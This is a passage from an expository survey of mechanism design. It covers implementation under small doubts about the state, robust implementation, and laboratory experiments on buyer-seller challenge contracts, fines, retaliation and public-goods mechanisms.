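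Avoiding dominated strategies does not always help in a direct mechanism. In another example, only player 1 has private information, and one of player 1's two types is indifferent between the two possible outcomes. Player 1 may therefore always send the same report. This makes player 2 worse off, but player 2 has nothing to report and so cannot react. The designer can fix this by giving player 2 a message that swaps the outcomes of player 1's two reports. If player 1 always sends the same report, player 2 gains by swapping, and the type who does care about the outcome then changes their report. Two equilibria remain, and both give the desired outcomes. In one, player 1 is honest and player 2 does not swap. In the other, player 1 reverses both reports and player 2 swaps the outcomes back.

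The designer may also want players to know more about each other. *Information About Other Players in Mechanism Design* (2024) studies how this information can eliminate bad equilibria by limiting what each player is willing to do.

### Small doubts about the state

Many mechanisms for goals that fail Maskin's condition work only if the players are completely certain of the state. *Implementation with Near-Complete Information* (Chung and Ely, 2002) illustrates this with two players and three outcomes, a, b and c. Player 1 always ranks them c, a, b. Player 2 ranks them a, b, c in state 1 and a, c, b in state 2. The designer wants a in state 1 and c in state 2. Player 1 chooses the row and player 2 chooses the column.

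| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | a | a |
| Bottom | b | c |

In state 1, the only equilibrium is Top and Left, which gives a. In state 2, Top and Left is still an equilibrium, and so is Bottom and Right, which gives c. But Left is dominated for player 2 in state 2, because when player 1 plays Bottom, Left gives b and Right gives c. If players avoid dominated messages, only the good equilibrium, Bottom and Right, remains in state 2.

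Now suppose that player 2, having seen evidence of state 2, thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the state is 1. Player 1 knows the state and might choose Bottom in state 1 and Top in state 2. Against that strategy, Left is better than Right for player 2, because it gives b instead of c in state 1 and makes no difference in state 2. Left is therefore no longer dominated, and Top and Left is an acceptable equilibrium that gives a in state 2. This holds however small the doubt is, as long as it is not zero.

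The same argument applies to every mechanism of this type. If a goal is not monotonic, some equilibrium m from state θ is also a Nash equilibrium in a state θ′ where its outcome is wrong. To rule out m in θ′, the designer must rely on some player's message in m being dominated there. But that message is not dominated in θ, so it does better in θ than any given alternative against some messages the others could send. This step assumes that players are not indifferent between outcomes that affect them differently. If the sender has even a slight suspicion that the state is θ, the message is no longer dominated. Chung and Ely conclude that only monotonic goals can still be implemented under all such doubts.

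In this argument, players are unsure of their own preferences. If they are unsure only about other people's, a dominated message stays dominated, and Chung and Ely find much less cause for concern. The second-price auction therefore avoids the problem when bidders know their own values, but a contract may not. An employer's attitude to risk can depend on future profits, which depend on how hard an employee worked, and the employee probably knows more about that than the employer does.

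Monotonic goals can still be implemented when players have small doubts of either kind. With three or more players and slightly stronger versions of Maskin's two conditions, Chung and Ely construct a mechanism in which honesty is strictly better than any deviation, so a small enough doubt cannot make a deviation profitable. Their mechanism uses an integer game, but the finite mechanism of Chen and colleagues is also robust to small changes in information.

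### Why the seller stops challenging

In the buyer-seller contract, doubts can destroy the good equilibrium as well as add a bad one. The buyer reports the quality, and the seller can challenge a report of "low". Aghion and colleagues assume that each party sees only a signal of the quality and that the buyer's signal is more accurate. Suppose both qualities are equally likely and, for either quality, there is a 1% chance that only the seller's signal is wrong and a 0.005% chance that only the buyer's is wrong.

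Suppose the buyer always reports honestly. A seller who saw "high" but hears "low" should then conclude, at odds of 200 to 1, that the buyer is right and the quality is low. A challenge would lose money, so the seller accepts the report. But a buyer who saw "high" can predict this, say "low", and pay 10 for a good that is almost certainly worth 14. Honesty is therefore not an equilibrium. Aghion and colleagues prove that even when players can randomize, no sequence of equilibria approaches honesty as the doubts shrink.

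A different pattern of doubts supports an equilibrium in which the buyer always says "low" and the seller never challenges. Suppose that when the signals disagree, the quality is almost certainly low. The buyer plans to refuse to buy the good at 6 after any challenge. This threat was empty when both were certain of high quality, but now the buyer can interpret a challenge as evidence that the seller saw "low". The buyer then refuses, expecting about 5 from refusing and 4 from buying, leaving aside the fine. A seller who saw "high" gets about 7 − 9 = −2 from challenging and 10 from accepting, so the seller accepts and the buyer gets a good worth 14 for 10.

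This equilibrium depends on a slightly perverse belief. A challenge costs the seller less when quality is high, so the buyer might more naturally take it as a sign of high quality. But sequential equilibrium, the solution concept used here, allows any belief that could result from rare mistakes, including mistakes much more common after a "low" signal. The general theorem for finite sequential mechanisms is similarly limited, because it may take a particular kind of small doubt to create a bad equilibrium.

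### Mechanisms that work whatever players believe

The bet in the auction requires the designer to know the bidders' beliefs. If Ann thinks Bob has a 90% chance of valuing the object at 10, she expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 from the bet even when both are honest. The object still goes to the right person, but the payments are wrong. A larger loss would deter Ann, but to set one the designer must know how confident a bidder might be.

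In 2005, Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris began a series of papers on robust mechanism design. Robust implementation requires a mechanism to succeed whatever the players believe about each other's types and about each other's beliefs. If each player's preferences depend only on their own type, secure implementation achieves this. Secure implementation requires honesty to be a dominant strategy and every Nash equilibrium to yield the desired outcome, which is possible for strategy-proof goals with the rectangular property.

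Beliefs then don't matter, for the following reason. Honesty is never worse than a lie, so a player who lies in a Bayesian equilibrium of the direct mechanism must do exactly as well as by telling the truth, whatever reports the player thinks the others might make. Therefore, unless someone has wrongly ruled out the others' actual types, every player is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, given the others' actual reports. By the rectangular property, the players' reports together give the same outcome as the truth.

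For example, suppose Ann and Bob are planning a shared workshop. Each unit of space is worth a to Ann and b to Bob, where both numbers are between 0 and 1. A workshop of size x costs x²/2, so the best size is a + b. The designer builds the sum of their reports, taxes each of them half the square of their own report, and pays the rest of the cost herself. Ann's utility from reporting m is

a(m + Bob's report) − m²/2,

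which is highest at m = a, whatever Bob reports. There are no ties, so no lie can be an equilibrium.

Lies become possible when each person's information matters to the other. Suppose that Ann and Bob have inspected different parts of the site, so a unit is worth a + γb to Ann and b + γa to Bob. The best size is now (1 + γ)(a + b). If Ann reports m and Bob reports m′, the designer can build (1 + γ)(m + m′) and charge Ann

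(1 + γ)(m²/2 + γmm′).

Ann's best report is then

a + γ(what she expects Bob to have found − what she expects him to report),

or the nearest permitted report. If Bob is honest, the bracket is zero whatever Ann believes about his findings. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium for all beliefs, a property called ex post incentive compatibility.

If γ is ½, truthful reporting is also the only equilibrium. Bob's report can be wrong by at most 1, so Ann's best report is wrong by at most ½, Bob's best reply to that by at most ¼, and so on down to zero. If γ is 2, errors can grow. Suppose each expects the other's finding to be ½ on average. If Bob always reports 1, Ann's best report is a − 1 or the nearest permitted number, which is 0. If Ann always reports 0, Bob wants to report b + 1, so he reports 1. These reports form an equilibrium in which the workshop's size is always 3, although the best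 size could be anything from 0 to 6. Bergemann and Morris proved in 2009 that for a broad class of such problems, no mechanism of any kind is robust if people's values depend too much on each other's information. In this example, the limit is γ = 1.

Mariann Ollár and Antonio Penta showed in 2017 that the designer can go beyond this limit if she knows a little about the players' beliefs. They design transfers that weaken the effect of one player's report on another's best report. In the workshop with γ = 2, suppose the designer knows that Ann expects Bob's finding to be ½ on average, whatever she has found herself. She can replace Bob's report in Ann's tax with ½, which gives

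3(m²/2 + m).

Ann's best report is now a + 2(½ − ½) = a, whatever she thinks Bob will report. With the same change to Bob's tax, the joint lie is no longer an equilibrium. If both are honest, Ann's expected tax is the same as before.

However, honesty now depends on the designer having accurate information. If Ann actually expects Bob's finding to be 0.6, she will report a + 0.2 if she can. Under the original tax, honesty would still have been an equilibrium, but the joint lie might have been one too.

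### Is equilibrium too much to ask?

For general mechanisms, Bergemann and Morris (2011) found that strict robust monotonicity is necessary and almost sufficient for robust implementation in equilibrium. In *Robust Implementation in Rationalizable Strategies in General Mechanisms*, Kunimoto and Saran (2021) study the case where players may mispredict each other's strategies and the designer wants every rationalizable outcome to be right. For social choice functions, implementation in rationalizable strategies is harder than implementation in equilibrium when players know the state, but easier when implementation must be robust.

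The reason is that a whistle-blower's objection must not tempt any type of that player when everyone behaves as intended. In equilibrium, all types of a player have the same expectations about the others' strategies, so a single objection has to be unattractive to all of them at once. With rationalizable behaviour, different types can expect different messages from the others. The designer can then restrict an objection to cases where the others send messages that the easily tempted types do not expect.

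The two conditions can differ only if the goal prescribes the same outcome for two different types of a player, whatever the other players' types. For example, a voter may be in a minority whether they are on the extreme left or the extreme right, whatever the others want, so the outcome is the same in both cases.

Robust implementation in equilibrium also requires an equilibrium to exist for all beliefs, and Kunimoto and Saran attribute the entire difference between the two kinds of robust implementation to this requirement. The goals that only the other kind can implement need infinite mechanisms that have no equilibrium for some beliefs. A designer who objects to integer games for these reasons will gain little from the result, since the two kinds are equivalent in finite mechanisms.

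Letting players move in turn also relaxes the condition. Müller (2018), in *Robust Implementation in Weakly Perfect Bayesian Strategies*, shows that this makes more goals robustly implementable, even if the designer assumes nothing about how players revise their beliefs after a surprise. Such revised beliefs sustained the bad equilibrium between the buyer and the seller.

### Finding the lies and the payments

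If the designer knows the players' beliefs and can use taxes, and there are finitely many types, strong implementation becomes a finite problem. Thielen and Krumke call a message that exposes a lie a flag. Building on Mookherjee and Reichelstein, they show that a goal is strongly implementable exactly when some payments make honesty an equilibrium and every bad equilibrium of the direct mechanism can be broken by a flag that would not tempt honest players. In the auction, the bet is such a flag. Adding a flag can create new equilibria in which someone uses it, so the general construction also gives another player extra messages, called counterflags, to prevent this.

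Weak implementation is easier to check than strong implementation. With two players and ten types each, honest reporting is an equilibrium if 180 inequalities hold, one for each combination of player, type and false report. For strong implementation, each player has 10¹⁰ ways to assign a report to each type, so there are 10²⁰ joint strategies to check.

A computer can examine these one at a time and reuse the same memory if the payments fit in it. Thielen and Krumke prove that they do, because the number of digits in each payment need only grow polynomially with the size of the problem. The payments can still be too large for anyone to make, since even a 100-digit number takes little memory to store. The finished mechanism may also be too long to write down, because the construction adds messages for each bad equilibrium, and the number of these can grow exponentially.

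With a single player, the problem can be solved in polynomial time because flags don't help. If a lie is an equilibrium for this player, it must be as good as the truth, so any flag the player prefers to the lie is also one they prefer to the truth. The designer must therefore find payments that make each type strictly prefer its own outcome to every other outcome that f selects, and linear programming can determine whether such payments exist.

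## Do people play these mechanisms as the theory predicts?

A mechanism with only good equilibria helps a designer only if people reach an equilibrium. The sequential mechanisms also require players to trust each other to respond sensibly to moves that nobody should make in equilibrium. Economists have studied this closely for the contract that lets a seller challenge a buyer's report of quality.

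### Buyers who expect a fine for honesty

In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (2018), Aghion, Fehr and colleagues tested such a contract on 348 students at the University of Melbourne. The good was worth 70 or 20 to the buyer, and both players knew which. A buyer who announced a high value paid 35, and one who announced a low value paid 10. If the seller challenged the announcement, the buyer paid a fine of 25 and could then buy the good for 75 after announcing a high value or 25 after announcing a low one. If the buyer bought, the seller received the fine. If the buyer refused, the seller also paid 25 and nobody got the good.

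The table shows what a buyer earns when the good is worth 70, assuming the buyer chooses the more profitable response to a challenge.

| Announcement | Seller accepts | Seller challenges |
|---|---|---|
| High (true) | 35 | −25 |
| Low (false) | 60 | 20 |

In theory, the seller challenges only lies, so the buyer compares 35 with 20 and tells the truth. The students played ten rounds, each with a new partner. Sellers behaved almost exactly as predicted, challenging 93% of lies and only 4% of honest announcements of high quality. Buyers who had lied nearly always bought the good when challenged. Yet buyers with a high-quality good lied 31% of the time, and about a quarter of them were still lying in the last four rounds.

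To find out why, Aghion and colleagues ran longer sessions with 90 new subjects and rewarded buyers for stating their beliefs accurately. On average, buyers expected sellers to challenge 30% of honest announcements and 59% of lies, but sellers actually challenged 9% and 85%. Buyers' beliefs implied that they would earn about 17 by telling the truth and about 36 by lying, while the actual challenge rates implied about 30 and 26. In 73% of the cases where buyers told the truth, their own beliefs implied that a lie would have paid better. Much of the honesty therefore seems to have come from a preference for telling the truth rather than from the fines.

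Experience did not correct these beliefs, because a buyer who always lies never learns how sellers respond to honesty. About 27% of the buyers lied in all of the last ten rounds, and they told 64% of all the lies. Aghion and colleagues note that this behaviour fits a self-confirming equilibrium, in which nobody sees anything that contradicts their beliefs. It also matches a bad Nash equilibrium of the contract. If the seller threatens to challenge even an honest announcement of "high", the buyer does best to lie, accept the challenge and buy the good. Subgame perfection excludes this threat, because carrying it out would leave the seller with −25 instead of 35. A sizeable minority of buyers still acted as if they believed the threat, so the contract did not reliably remove the bad equilibrium.

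In sessions with another 82 subjects, a simpler contract removed the threat by barring sellers from challenging an announcement of "high", and lies fell to 7% among subjects who already had ten rounds of experience. This contract fails when both sides have something to reveal, so it is not a general replacement.

### One wrong signal in a hundred

The 348 students also played ten rounds in which each player saw only a signal of the quality, which was correct 95% of the time in some sessions and 90% in others. Lies rose from 31% to 46% with the 95% signals and to 52% with the 90% signals. In a further test with 82 subjects, lies were about as common with signals that were correct 99% of the time as with the 95% signals.

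This supports the 2012 analysis by Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, in which small doubts destroy the honest equilibrium, but the details fit less well. Sellers still challenged at least 85% of lies, so lying was not profitable. If players care only about money, then in the equilibrium the experimenters consider most plausible, sellers challenge some honest reports of low quality but buyers never lie. Sellers did make more of these false challenges, about 20% instead of 5%. But the buyers' lies fit this kind of equilibrium only if buyers are also willing to lose money to punish a seller.

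### Why large fines provoke retaliation

The fine was 25 in all these sessions. A larger fine might have helped, since buyers thought that sellers were more likely to challenge lies than honest announcements. If the average beliefs had stayed the same, a fine above about 95 would have made honesty look more profitable than lying.

Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that large fines create a different problem. Their experiment, which first appeared in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2014), used a fine of 250, though in theory any fine above 85 would have been enough. The seller first chose between high effort, which cost 120 and made the good worth 260 to the buyer, and low effort, which cost 30 and made it worth 120. The buyer then announced a value between 100 and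 300, in steps of 20, and paid a price that rose with the announcement. A challenged buyer paid the fine and could buy the good for 5 more than the announced value. The theory predicts high effort, an honest announcement of 260 and a payoff of 70 for each player.

Most buyers instead understated the value slightly. After high effort, 54% of announcements were small lies, such as 240. Sellers challenged only about a quarter of these. They had good reason to hold back, since across both effort levels buyers refused the good after 56 of the 64 challenges to small lies. When a buyer refused, both players paid 250 and no trade took place.

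Suppose the good is worth 260 and the seller challenges an announcement of 240. The buyer has already lost the fine, so they would gain 15 by buying the good for 245. Refusing gives up that 15 but costs the seller 745: the price of 245, the buyer's fine of 250 and the seller's own fine of 250. The buyer can therefore punish the seller at a cost of about two cents for each dollar the seller loses. A seller who lets the lie pass gets 175, so a challenge is worthwhile only if the buyer will accept the offer more than 57% of the time.

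In the experiment with the fine of 25, refusing the good after a lie would have cost the buyer 45 and the seller 75, so the buyer would have given up 60 cents for each dollar the seller lost. Aghion and colleagues chose these payoffs to discourage retaliation. They report estimates, based on data from Fehr and colleagues, that people will give up between 17 and 46 cents to take a dollar from a seller who has rightly challenged them.

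Retaliation brings back the other bad equilibrium of the buyer-seller contract, in which the buyer lies and threatens to refuse the good after any challenge. The threat becomes credible if the buyer is angry enough to accept the loss from refusing. In the *Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) prove that every three-stage contract of this type whose price depends on the value can fail in this way when the buyer is sufficiently inclined to retaliate and the seller is not.

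Subjects' mistakes explain only some of the results. Fehr and colleagues gave 80 subjects a fuller explanation of both players' incentives and six practice rounds against a computer that always made the predicted moves. Small lies after high effort then fell from 54% to 19%, and sellers challenged 72% of them. But buyers still refused about half of the offers that followed a justified challenge after high effort. A pair earned 54.5 per round on average, less than the 90 they could expect with no mechanism.

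When players could later choose whether to keep the mechanism, buyers rejected it 57% of the time, almost the same rate as without the extra training. Answers to a questionnaire given two weeks before the main experiment also point to retaliation. Buyers who scored above the median for returning hostility were 29 percentage points more likely to tell a small lie after high effort, controlling for their beliefs about challenges.

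### What a smaller fine changed

Fehr and colleagues also compared fines of 250 and 80 in a version of the contract with prices 20 lower.

| | Fine of 250 | Fine of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 52 | 40 |
| Small lies, as a share of announcements | 16% | 14% |
| Small lies that sellers challenged | 59% | 93% |
| Offers that buyers refused after a challenged small lie | 79% | 64% |
| Announcements of 100 after high effort | 1% | 41% |
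| Honest announcements | 49% | 35% |

The smaller fine made sellers much more willing to challenge. Buyers retaliated somewhat less, but the difference was not statistically significant. That fits the incentives, because the smaller fine raises the buyer's cost of retaliating only from two cents per dollar to four, and even with no fine it would be six. A lower offer price would make refusal more costly, but the designer can't lower it much. After a buyer announces 240, the price must stay above 240, or a buyer who had told the truth would accept the offer too.

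The smaller fine also made a different lie attractive. A buyer with a good worth 260 could announce 100, pay the fine of 80 and buy the good for 105, for a certain profit of 75. An honest buyer earned 90 if the seller accepted the announcement but lost 80 if the seller challenged it, so lying was better for any buyer who thought the chance of a challenge was above 9%. With a fine of 250, the same lie would have lost the buyer 95. The larger fine therefore deterred big lies, but small lies stayed profitable because sellers were afraid to challenge them.

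Fehr and colleagues responded by redesigning the contract. In the new version, both players announce the value at the same time. If they disagree, the seller pays a fine and can then challenge the buyer. Even an honest seller pays the fine, because it is meant to make sellers more willing to challenge a lie. The seller is already angry with the lying buyer and has less to lose by challenging, since the fine is due either way. In the example above, a challenge that the buyer refuses now leaves the seller only 175 worse off than silence, instead of 425. Fehr and colleagues report high rates of honesty and efficiency with this mechanism.

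Fehr and colleagues' theory, however, supports only weak implementation. They prove that honesty is an equilibrium of the new contract for a wider range of retaliatory preferences. But they also give a case in which a joint lie is an equilibrium of the new contract, although every equilibrium of the old contract is honest. If both players announce 240, they trade immediately and nobody pays a fine, so a seller who expects the buyer to say 240 may say it too. The high rates of honesty are evidence that people can reach the honest equilibrium, but a different group might settle on the joint lie.

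### Small fines and no fines

Abreu and Matsushima's mechanism avoids large fines by splitting a decision into many small parts. In 1996, Martin Sefton and Abdullah Yavas tested versions with 4, 8 and 12 stages. According to Fehr and colleagues, the 8- and 12-stage versions performed worse than the 4-stage version, even though only the longer two gave players the right incentives. In 2002, Elena Katok, Sefton and Yavas tested simultaneous and sequential versions and concluded that people carry out only a few steps of the required reasoning.

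With the right incentives, players do not have to choose among equilibria in this mechanism, so the bad outcomes probably come from the long chain of reasoning that Glazer and Rosenthal criticised. Fehr and colleagues, and Aghion and colleagues, therefore limited their own experiments to mechanisms that require two steps of backward induction.

A mechanism without fines, in which one player prices the options and the other chooses, has done better. Funaki and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which efficiency was high with two players and two options, both with and without a right to reject the prices. This result was not guaranteed, because in theory the second player can retaliate without lowering her own payoff. In the example of the two sisters, Victoria gets 5 from every option, so she could reduce Sophia's payoff from 10 to 3 by keeping the firm instead of merging it, and still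 get 5 herself.

### Why people may or may not settle down

For public goods, experimenters have mostly studied whether people find an equilibrium by trial and error. In the park example, Groves and Ledyard's mechanism has exactly one equilibrium, but the residents may not reach it. Fehr and colleagues cite experiments by Yan Chen and Charles Plott (1996), Chen and Fang-Fang Tang (1998) and Paul Healy (2006) as evidence that a property called supermodularity helps the mechanism provide public goods.

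A game is supermodular if a player's gain from raising their own message never shrinks when others raise theirs. Best replies then move in the same direction as the other players' messages. If messages have upper and lower limits, rounds of best replies can only move them up when everyone starts at the lower limit, and only down when everyone starts at the upper one. Players who start in between and respond to the last round stay between these two paths. If the game has only one equilibrium, both paths lead to it, so everyone ends up there.

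In Groves and Ledyard's mechanism, when the others ask for a larger park, an extra hectare is worth less to a resident, so the resident wants to ask for less. But the resident also pays a charge for straying from the others' average, which is a reason to ask for more. The charge grows with γ, and the game is supermodular if γ is at least n times the rate at which anyone's marginal value falls. With three residents whose marginal values fall by 1 per hectare, γ must be at least 3.

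If sᵢ is the sum of the others' numbers and aᵢ is resident i's value for the first bit of land (5, 4 or 3 per hectare), the best reply is

mᵢ = [aᵢ − 2 + (γ/3 − 1)sᵢ]/(1 + 2γ/3).

Suppose all three numbers start 1 above equilibrium, and everyone then gives a best reply to the previous round. The table shows how far each number is from equilibrium after one round, with a minus sign if it is too low.

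| γ | Error after one round | What happens over time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.25 | The errors alternate and grow |
| 1 | −0.8 | The errors alternate and shrink |
| 3 | 0 | Everyone is at the equilibrium |
| 6 | 0.4 | The errors shrink quickly |
| 100 | 0.96 | The errors shrink slowly |

The equilibrium size of the park is 2 hectares for every γ, so the charge affects only how the residents reach it. If the charge is too small, they overreact to each other. If it is very large, each resident stays so close to the others' average that the group hardly moves. With γ = 1, play converges even though the game is not supermodular, so supermodularity is sufficient but not necessary for convergence.

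Walker's mechanism has no such constant to adjust. In the same park, resident i's best reply is

mᵢ = aᵢ − 2 − 2mᵢ₊₂,

so an error of 0.1 in one resident's number leads another resident to make an error of 0.2 in the opposite direction in the next round, and then a third to make an error of 0.4. Residents who respond to the last round in this way will move further from the equilibrium each time.
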